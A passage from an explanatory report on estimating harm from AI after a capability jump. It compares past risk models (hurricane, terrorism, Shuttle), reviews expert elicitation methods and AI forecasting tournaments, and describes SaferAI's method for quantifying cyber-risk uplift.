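The new rates raised the model's estimate of annual losses by about 40%. The Herald-Tribune calculated that this left insurers $82 billion short of what they now needed. Insurers tried to close the gap by raising premiums and cancelling policies.

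| 2006 to 2010 | RMS's five-year view | Long-run average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane landfalls | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Major landfalls | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Insured losses | $67 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion |

The losses come from a report by the consultancy Karen Clark & Co., summarised in Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. RMS's two main competitors, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, had forecast $60 billion and $68 billion. Pielke had calculated after three seasons that RMS could beat the long-run average only if seven hurricanes, five of them major, struck in 2009 and 2010. None did, and the next major hurricane to make landfall in the United States was Harvey, in August 2017.

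The modellers replied that their critics had misunderstood the figures. RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that its model estimated an annual average over many five-year periods and did not predict the next five years. EQECAT's David Smith pointed out that the comparison depends on the starting year. Insured losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, while the models gave $12 billion to $13 billion. Muir-Wood had made a similar argument in 2007, after two quiet seasons, in a statement included in Pielke (2007), *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*. Pielke asked whether RMS still stood by its forecast that losses from 2006 to 2010 would be 40% above average.

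The modellers are largely right about the statistics. Hurricane damage varies so much from year to year that Pielke calculates a yearly mean of $11.3 billion but a median of $1.2 billion, so losses over a short period often fall below even a correct average. Hurricane counts are only slightly better evidence. Four weaker hurricanes and no major ones are about 3.5 times as probable under the long-run average as under the panel's rates, so a reader who started with even odds would still give the panel more than a one-in-five chance of having been right. The 11 seasons without a major landfall, from 2006 to 2016, favour the long-run rate by about 9 to 1. They would have been very unlikely under that rate too, but the longest quiet spell in a century looks unusual under any rate.

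Smith's point about the starting year also applies to RMS, which convened its panel just after two extreme seasons, when any recent average would look high. Five years of results cannot support a five-year estimate if they cannot count against it. Telling 0.9 major hurricanes a year from 0.7 would take about 150 years of landfalls, by the formula for detection delay. Meanwhile, RMS was telling clients to manage their risks in line with the higher rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006).

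Pielke worries that nobody could learn from the outcome in either case. RMS later produced a set of 20 models, whose forecasts for the next few years ranged from 8% below the long-run average to 43% above it. One of them was almost certain to out-predict the long-run average by luck, and it would take decades to distinguish luck from skill. Pielke therefore advises people to start from the long record and, if they depart from it, to say openly that they are hedging and why.

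Karen Clark reports in a Society of Actuaries magazine (2009) that AIR chose by itself to stop forecasting ocean temperatures in 2007, which cut the increase in its loss estimates from 40% to 16%. Florida's commission on hurricane models had not accepted any company's five-year version by then.

### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers had no usable record of past losses to weigh against expert judgment. They paid out more than $30 billion, and *Assessing the nature and role of terrorism risk models* notes that nobody had modelled such a concentration of insured value in central Manhattan. In late 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and committed the government to sharing large losses. Insurers had until 24 February 2003 to comply, so they needed prices within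 months.

AIR based its estimates of attack frequency on expert opinion. According to *AIR Terrorism Loss Estimation Model* (Seaquist, 2002), for each terrorist group, experts judged how often it would attack and which targets, weapons and places it would prefer. AIR then distributed those attacks across a list of individual landmarks, assigning more to buildings of high symbolic value. The experts came from the FBI, the CIA and the defence and energy departments, according to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003). AIR used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and get anonymous feedback on what the others think.

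RMS also consulted officials, but relied more on game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate one another. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) explains why RMS did not treat major attacks as a Poisson process, in which one event does not change the chance of the next. Governments tighten security after a major attack, which makes another one soon afterwards less likely, whereas they cannot stop a second hurricane. Attackers also adapt. The United States strengthened its embassies after the bombings of 1998, and in 2003 terrorists in Istanbul scouted the American mission but bombed the British consulate. The number of attacks on one target can therefore fall because the attackers have moved to another. Both effects matter for any harm that people cause deliberately, including attacks with AI.

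Regulators disliked prices that rested on opinion. In January 2003 Larry Mirel, the insurance commissioner of Washington, D.C., called such ratings "highly speculative", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Price Battles Begin; D.C. Regulator Questions Data*. The ratings treated the city as twice as likely a target as neighbouring Maryland and Virginia, although one of the September 11 planes had hit the Pentagon, in Virginia. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003) describes how New York's regulator rejected increases of 150% and settled on a cap of 25%. Some of the final prices therefore came from bargaining as much as from estimates of frequency.

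The panels are hard to compare with what followed, partly because Seaquist gives no attack frequencies. PropertyCasualty360's *Increased Terrorism Risk in U.S* (2005) reported that in September 2005 RMS judged that the risk of an attack on US soil had fallen slightly, but that the risk of extreme attacks over the next five years, including chemical and nuclear ones, had risen. No such extreme attack happened in the United States in those years.

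In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of laws, expected a seven-year extension of the terrorism reinsurance programme to cost the government about $7.7 billion (CBO, *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*). Such an estimate is an average over many possible outcomes, weighted by the opinions of industry experts (CBO, 2014). By June 2014, with six months of the extension left, the government had paid nothing since the programme began in 2002.

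Whether zero payments discredit the estimate of $7.7 billion, or $1.1 billion a year, depends on what kind of attack the experts had in mind. If they assumed a 1% chance each year of a $110 billion payment, the probability of seven years without one was 93%. If they assumed a 20% chance of a $5.5 billion payment, it was 21%. Experts have to state frequency and severity separately, because nobody can check their judgment from an average cost alone.

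The modellers did eventually use data to revise their estimates of attack frequency. Large attacks were too rare to help, so they counted plots as well. RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* (2014) cites a decade of attack and plot data as the reason for lowering the estimated frequency of large attacks in Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. AIR Worldwide (2016), which still used an expert panel, raised its estimate for the United States. Foiled plots serve the same purpose as precursors in nuclear safety and have the same weakness, because a fall in foiled plots can mean fewer plotters or plotters who hide better.

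### Reasons for dropping data

| Case | What people did with the record | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities | Kept one from stable house prices and older kinds of loan | 0.12% of AAA-rated CDOs default in five years | About 28% |
| Shuttle boosters | Dropped nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | A loss on the 25th flight |
| Hurricanes | Replaced most of a century with a panel's five-year view | 0.9 major US landfalls a year | None from 2006 to 2016 |
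| Terrorism | Had none that was usable, and asked panels | $7.7 billion of federal payments in seven years | None by June 2014 |

These four cases are well known mostly because the estimates looked bad afterwards. When an insurer's old data kept working, newspapers had nothing to investigate. The cases therefore can't show whether people keep old data too long more often than they drop it too soon. They are more useful for comparing the reasons people gave.

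Feynman and the NASA managers both discounted old failures. Feynman did so because engineers had found and fixed particular faults, and the timing of the failures supported this. The managers did so because they put the Shuttle in a separate category of vehicles with crews. That reason can't be checked in the same way, and it doesn't limit the size of the discount. Careful inspection might plausibly halve a failure rate, but the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 required a 2,000-fold reduction from 1 in 50, which no known improvement could achieve.

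The hurricane panel had a better reason than the managers, since more storms were forming, but it lacked evidence that the change had reached the coast, where the insured houses were. By contrast, the rating agencies had a sound reason to discount their data, because lenders were making new kinds of loans, but they didn't act on it in time.

In three of the cases, money or ambition gave people a reason to prefer the estimate they got. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, NASA wanted to keep flying, and, as Pielke pointed out, many of RMS's clients stood to gain from higher premiums. This doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a good reason to have people write down their arguments before anyone knows what the estimate will be. A National Academies committee that reviewed the Shuttle's risk assessments urged analysts to document a rationale for every probability, including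 the facts that point to a higher one, such as the long-run failure rate of solid rocket motors.

In the worked case, "the new model is far more capable" is the kind of reason the managers gave. Sorting the old incidents into software flaws and phone calls is closer to Feynman's method, because anyone can check the sorting against the incident reports.

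## How well do experts judge risk after a jump?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. It includes writing down the reasons for an estimate, as the National Academies committee urged. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe elicitation as a method for critical decisions when data are absent or uninformative, which is roughly the situation after a capability jump. The experts' estimate of 8 incidents a year in the worked case would come from such a procedure. Researchers have tested these procedures for decades, mostly in fields that were not changing quickly. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to check how well experts judge a jump.

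### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risk, collects its expert estimates with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) because historical data are scarce, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) explains how to run it.

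Suppose an analyst wants an estimate for the worked case. The analyst recruits a diverse group and writes a question that everyone will read the same way, such as how many serious incidents of this kind will happen in the year after the jump if use stays level. Each expert investigates alone and then privately gives four answers: the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. One expert might say 3, 16, 8 and 60%. To compare experts, the analyst stretches every range to the same confidence level, here 90%, by multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5:

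low = 8 − 1.5 × 5 = 0.5, high = 8 + 1.5 × 8 = 20

The experts then see one another's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion of why the answers differ, without pushing for agreement. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second set of answers, which the analyst averages. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, explains that anonymity and the lack of a forced consensus protect individual judgments from peer pressure.

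The evidence for the protocol is fairly good. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared the answers with what happened. The groups' pooled answers were nearly always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. The protocol has also helped groups predict which research findings would replicate, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*. Much of this evidence comes from people who helped develop the protocol, and none of these tests involved a technology whose capabilities had just jumped.

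### Cooke's classical model

The IDEA protocol usually weights all experts equally. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed around 1990, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not.

For each question, an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% point. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer falls below the 5% point in 5% of the questions, between the 5% and 50% points in 45%, between the 50% and 95% points in 45%, and above the 95% point in 5%. Write p for these four expected shares and s for the shares that actually occur over N questions. The analyst computes

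discrepancy = 2N × sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much discrepancy by chance. For large N, the discrepancy follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss 2 answers, one on each side, can score a perfect 1. With 4 evenly split misses, the score is 0.62, and with 8 it is 0.006.

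The model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The calibration score varies far more than the information score, so an expert with 8 misses gets almost no weight compared with an expert with 4.

Researchers disagree about whether Cooke's method beats equal weights. The method chooses the cutoff that makes the pooled answer score best on the calibration questions, so a comparison on those same questions favours it. Robert Clemen (2008) instead left out one question at a time and used weights from the others to predict it. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Cooke objected that this test is unfair because leaving out a question that an expert got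 badly wrong raises that expert's weight on that question. Colson and Cooke (2017) then used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

That result combines calibration with information. Equal weighting gave better-calibrated answers, while Cooke's weights gave much more informative ranges. This trade-off is worrying after a jump, when a range that is too narrow is a bigger concern than one that is too wide.

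Calibration questions are also a problem, because their answers must already exist and so mostly describe the old systems. An expert who knows the old incident record well may get a high weight without understanding the new models. Writing good questions also takes specialists away from the panel. In the oyster parasite study described in *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, two specialists helped write 15 calibration questions and then could not sit on the panel. An estimator could partly avoid the first problem by asking about post-jump events whose outcomes will be known within weeks, such as how many exploited security flaws the US government will list next month. Those questions would test knowledge of the new conditions but not of serious harm.

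Nobody has settled which procedure for eliciting expert judgment is best. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on healthcare decisions by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols, including IDEA and Cooke's.

### Pooling the answers

A group of experts can discuss their judgments until they agree, or an analyst can combine them with a formula. The choice of formula matters a great deal for rare events. In 2025 Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median answer was 0.3%, a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were 1% or higher. If three experts gave estimates of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, their mean would be 0.44%, and their geometric mean, which suits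 answers that differ by multiples, would be 0.11%. Neither method is wrong, but the mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean gives much more influence to the lowest.

Pooling can also hide a disagreement that the data could help to settle. Suppose half the panel in the worked case thinks the jump changed nothing and expects 2 incidents a year, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 3.1. The other half expects 14 a year, with a range of 7.6 to 22. Averaging the probabilities gives a mean of 8 and a range of about 1.2 to 20, almost the same as the experts' prior. But the pooled distribution has two separate humps, with very little probability between 3.5 and 7. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead would give 4.3 to 12.6, which excludes both halves' central estimates.

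The 2 incidents in the six months after the jump are nearly four times as probable if the first half of the panel is right than if the second half is. Updating the two views separately gives an estimate of 3.8 incidents a year, while the smooth prior, with the same mean and nearly the same range, gives 5.3. An analyst should therefore keep every individual answer, because the summary "8 a year, range 1.4 to 19" fits both a split panel and one whose answers are spread smoothly.

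### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on other subjects. By 2025 the outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

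Both groups greatly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

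The experts came closer, but this may be because they tend to expect faster progress, rather than because they understand technology better. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

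Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Using these rules is equivalent to relying on the old incident record, and they should do worst after a jump.

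The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were also all close to zero. Weighting experts by their record therefore cannot show whether the optimists or the pessimists about long-run risk deserve more trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly moved either side.

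### When the capability arrives and what it does

An expert forecasting harm from a future AI system judges both when a capability will arrive and how much harm it will then cause. The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, separated these two judgments. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

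The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The researchers and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities in the study.

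An expert who puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall can have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, even if the risk without it were zero. Median answers to different questions need not combine exactly, but the logic holds for each expert. Once the capability exists, the 0.3% is out of date by the experts' own account. An estimator can therefore correct a timing error as soon as it is discovered by switching to the conditional forecast, which is a strong reason to collect conditional forecasts before a jump.

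Nobody knows whether the fivefold increase is right. By the formula for detection delay, it would take more than 300 years of counting epidemics to tell an annual risk of 1.5% from one of 0.3%. The experts' judgments about safeguards are equally untested. They thought the risk would be 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, but only 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

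Parry and colleagues tested predictions about one link between AI capability and harm. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came out, superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

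| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In this case the forecasters overestimated AI, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the largest errors. The trial was small. A rate of 5.2% in a group of about 77 people is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 13%, so AI might still have doubled the novices' chances, but the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. AI capabilities arrived sooner than experts expected but, at least in this trial, helped less. In the 2026 hacking data, too, the number of published flaws grew much faster than the number exploited.

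The forecasters expected harm to rise proportionally less than skill. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and to 1.3% if half the AI group succeeded. In their view, a fivefold gain at one step roughly doubles the final risk because the other steps stay as hard as before. In the worked case, the same ratio would raise 2 incidents a year to 4.7, while a full fivefold increase would raise them to 10. Hacking has different steps from biology, so the ratio may not carry over.

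The later survey also casts some doubt on the earlier 1.5%. Its participants gave a median estimate of 0.3% several months after o3 had matched the virologists. They were different people and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, but if most experts thought this result implied a fivefold increase in risk, the median should have been well above 0.3%. Perhaps many had not heard of the result. Asking about one alarming scenario may also draw attention to it, so that people give a higher estimate than they would after it had come true.

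### The expert panel since 2025

Since mid-2025 the institute has surveyed a standing group of more than 300 experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this approach as a possible remedy for some weaknesses of one-off surveys.

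Experts have again expected gains in AI capabilities to come later than they did. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented there that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and earlier models had together solved three. In the round that ended on 11 May 2026, the median expert expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours, measured at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed.

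Forecasts are often too low, but not always. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Those forecasters looked only one year ahead, which leaves less room for a jump.

The wording of a question can let a forecast score well even if the forecaster has little insight into what AI can do. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. There are seven of these mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved a result on the Navier–Stokes equations after 88 hours of work (Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof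 to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). But the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after publication. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of that rule, and 40% for 2030. A forecaster who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics would also give a low chance for 2027, and would also score well.

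The deadlines for the questions about harm have not yet passed. In the May and June 2026 round, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The median forecast for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The next round, in June and July, covered benefits such as fewer deaths from disease, mostly decades ahead.

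The cybercrime forecasts are the most useful of these for the worked case. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The last column extends that growth.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Growth of 27% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
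| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even if AI matches or beats the best humans at everything, the median expert expects less cybercrime by 2031 than the recent trend alone would produce. The trend may well slow, since it covers only three years and much of the growth is in fraud. But the tournament's forecasters could not beat a rule that extends past trends, so an estimator should ask these experts why they expect growth to slow. The FBI's cybercrime total for 2026 will be an early check on their forecasts.

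In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement among experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. Nobody has scored experts' forecasts of those economic effects. If disagreement about harm has the same sources, better forecasts of capabilities would narrow the range of experts' estimates only a little.

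### Biases after a jump

Experts may overreact to a striking demonstration, as the hurricane panel that met six weeks after Katrina probably did. The AI panel showed little sign of this. Its members rated, on a ten-level scale, the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The experts' average rose by only 0.20 levels, and about three quarters of the participants who answered both times moved by no more than one level. But a question about 2040 is a weak test of how alarmed they were about harm this year.

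Parry and colleagues found that, of the 65 people who answered again after the laboratory trial, 30 left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These changes seem proportionate. But when the same people forecast the success rate of AI users in a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of their answers ran from 6% to 7.5%, a much narrower range than one small trial with older models can justify. Before the results, the researchers had asked people how various outcomes would change their estimates. An analyst can therefore detect an overreaction by comparing the planned change with the actual one, but there is no good evidence yet that asking in advance prevents overreaction.

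Anchoring on the old rate is better documented. Many panel members who gave low odds on the Millennium Prize question pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, which is a past rate much like an old incident record. The IDEA protocol asks experts for the limits of their range before their best guess, partly to reduce anchoring. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) found that also asking experts how confident they were in their range reduced overconfidence. A wider range helps after a jump, but it can still be centred on the wrong value.

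Survey designers can supply the anchor themselves. The institute prints a historical baseline beside many of its questions, such as the 1.5-hour time horizon at the start of the April round. In a stable field, a baseline makes answers more accurate. After a jump, an analyst could measure the anchoring directly, with almost no extra work, by showing the old rate to a random half of the experts and comparing the two halves' answers.

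The wording of a question also affects what its results mean. The panel's first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. That share is not a probability of rapid progress, because someone can be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think it almost impossible that most will. The institute corrected its report, as its *Introducing LEAP* records.

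Shared sources make a panel less informative than its size suggests. Panel members who gave high odds on the Millennium Prize often cited the same statement of January 2025, by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, that a solution was a year or a year and a half away. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

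independent ones. The 277 experts who answered that round would be worth about five if ρ were 0.2, and recruiting thousands more could never raise the figure above five.

Treating ten experts in the worked case as independent, each worth three months of observation, would give 30 months of "data" and an estimate of 7.3 incidents a year instead of 5.3. The private first round of the IDEA protocol stops experts from copying one another, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same article. Discussion spreads useful information but also makes answers more alike. After the laboratory trial, for instance, forecasts of outbreak risk converged once people had seen the result and one another's answers. The narrower range is not evidence that the group had information beyond the trial result and the original forecasts. Asking experts for their sources and grouping answers by source before averaging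 would deal with shared sources more directly, but the effect on accuracy is untested.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Leaders of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does, according to the institute's launch post. Within the panel, computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers gave similar answers about the Millennium Prize, so working in industry made little visible difference on that question. Selection could still skew the answers of all four groups, because people who think AI matters are more likely to work on it.

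A stake in the outcome is a poor reason to ignore someone altogether. Many low forecasters said nothing about Hassabis's statement or dismissed such pronouncements from companies. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. The proof came 20 months after Hassabis spoke, from a rival company, so Hassabis, despite his stake, was much closer than the institute's neutral president. This is a single case, and it concerns a capability, which company leaders have inside knowledge about. They have less inside knowledge about harm and more reason to give a low figure. In principle, Cooke's method deals with stakes by weighting people by their accuracy, whatever their employer, but there are still almost no resolved questions about harm after a jump in AI capabilities on which to score anyone.

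## How do today's AI risk assessments combine incident data with expert estimates?

SaferAI, a non-profit, uses past data to estimate harm without AI and asks experts only how AI changes it, collecting their estimates with the IDEA protocol. Limiting what experts estimate makes sense because nobody can yet check how accurately they predict harm after a jump in AI capabilities. SaferAI's researchers published the method in December 2025, with a first application to hacking.

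### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. For hacking, they cross kinds of attacker, target and attack, which can give 560 combinations, and keep a few that are realistic, mostly common in past data and open to help from AI. The second step splits each scenario into factors:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

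The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker must complete, such as getting into a network and then encrypting its files. If an attacker can try two routes to the same step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), so routes that work 30% and 20% of the time give a combined chance of 44%.

The third step sets the baseline, which is the value of each factor when attackers get no useful help from AI. The researchers take these values from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews them. To test the review, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The specialist objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

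In the fourth step, the researchers choose benchmarks relevant to each factor, and in the fifth, experts estimate the uplift. For each factor, the experts see about five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty and estimate, for each one, what the factor would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. Their answers form a curve from test score to risk, so an analyst can read off a new model's risk once it has been tested. Experts skip any probability with a baseline of at least 85%, because AI has little room to raise it.

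In the last step, a computer fits a distribution to each expert's range for each factor. It then picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for expected annual harm.

In the worked case, suppose the old rate of 2 incidents a year came from 20 criminal groups that each made 10 attempts a year, and that 1% of the attempts succeeded. Experts might judge that the new model brings in 5 more groups, lets each group make 12 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 1.5%. The new rate is then 25 × 12 × 1.5%, or 4.5 incidents a year, which is 2.25 times the old one.

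### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. It grades attackers from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The last column compares estimated annual harm when attackers have the best AI of October 2025 with harm when they have no AI. At that time, the best systems solved about 55% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest problems, and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

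| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rose most |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rose |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rose |
| 3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Rose |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rose |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fell |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Rose |
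| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Rose |
| 5 | Espionage against states | Fell |

The estimates rose further for a future AI system that could solve every task on both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor explained most of the rise across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers calculate each factor's share of the rise by comparing the logarithms of the increases. In the worked case, the number of groups, the number of attempts and the success rate were multiplied by 1.25, 1.2 and 1.5, so they account for 28%, 22% and 50% of the rise.

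Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed. Each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. The process took weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible figures.

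The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the humans expected a far larger increase in annual harm, which could be more than ten times the simulated estimate.

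No data can yet show whether the human or the simulated experts were closer. Attackers exploited about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many software flaws in 2026 as in 2025, a modest rise, but that count leaves out the number of victims and the damage to each, where the two groups disagreed most. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop brought together specialists in AI risk, also consider it circular to ask AI models to estimate the danger from systems built the same way.

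The experts' answers had problems too. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI ability. Estimates far from the group's average should have come with wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 across experts and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

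The two falls in the table are probably in part an artefact of how the simulation handles ranges. For a quantity such as damage, it calculates

mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) ÷ 6

Suppose a baseline has limits of 1 and 20 and a most likely value of 2, so its mean is 4.8. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the most likely value to 3, with limits of 2 and 4. The mean is now 3.0, so the simulation records a 38% fall even though the expert raised the most likely value by half. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. They also gave a substantive reason for the falls, which was that AI tools might mislead or slow down highly skilled attackers.

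### A baseline and a multiplier instead of a weight

This method takes the old level of harm from past data and the change since then from experts, so the estimator doesn't have to choose a credibility weight.

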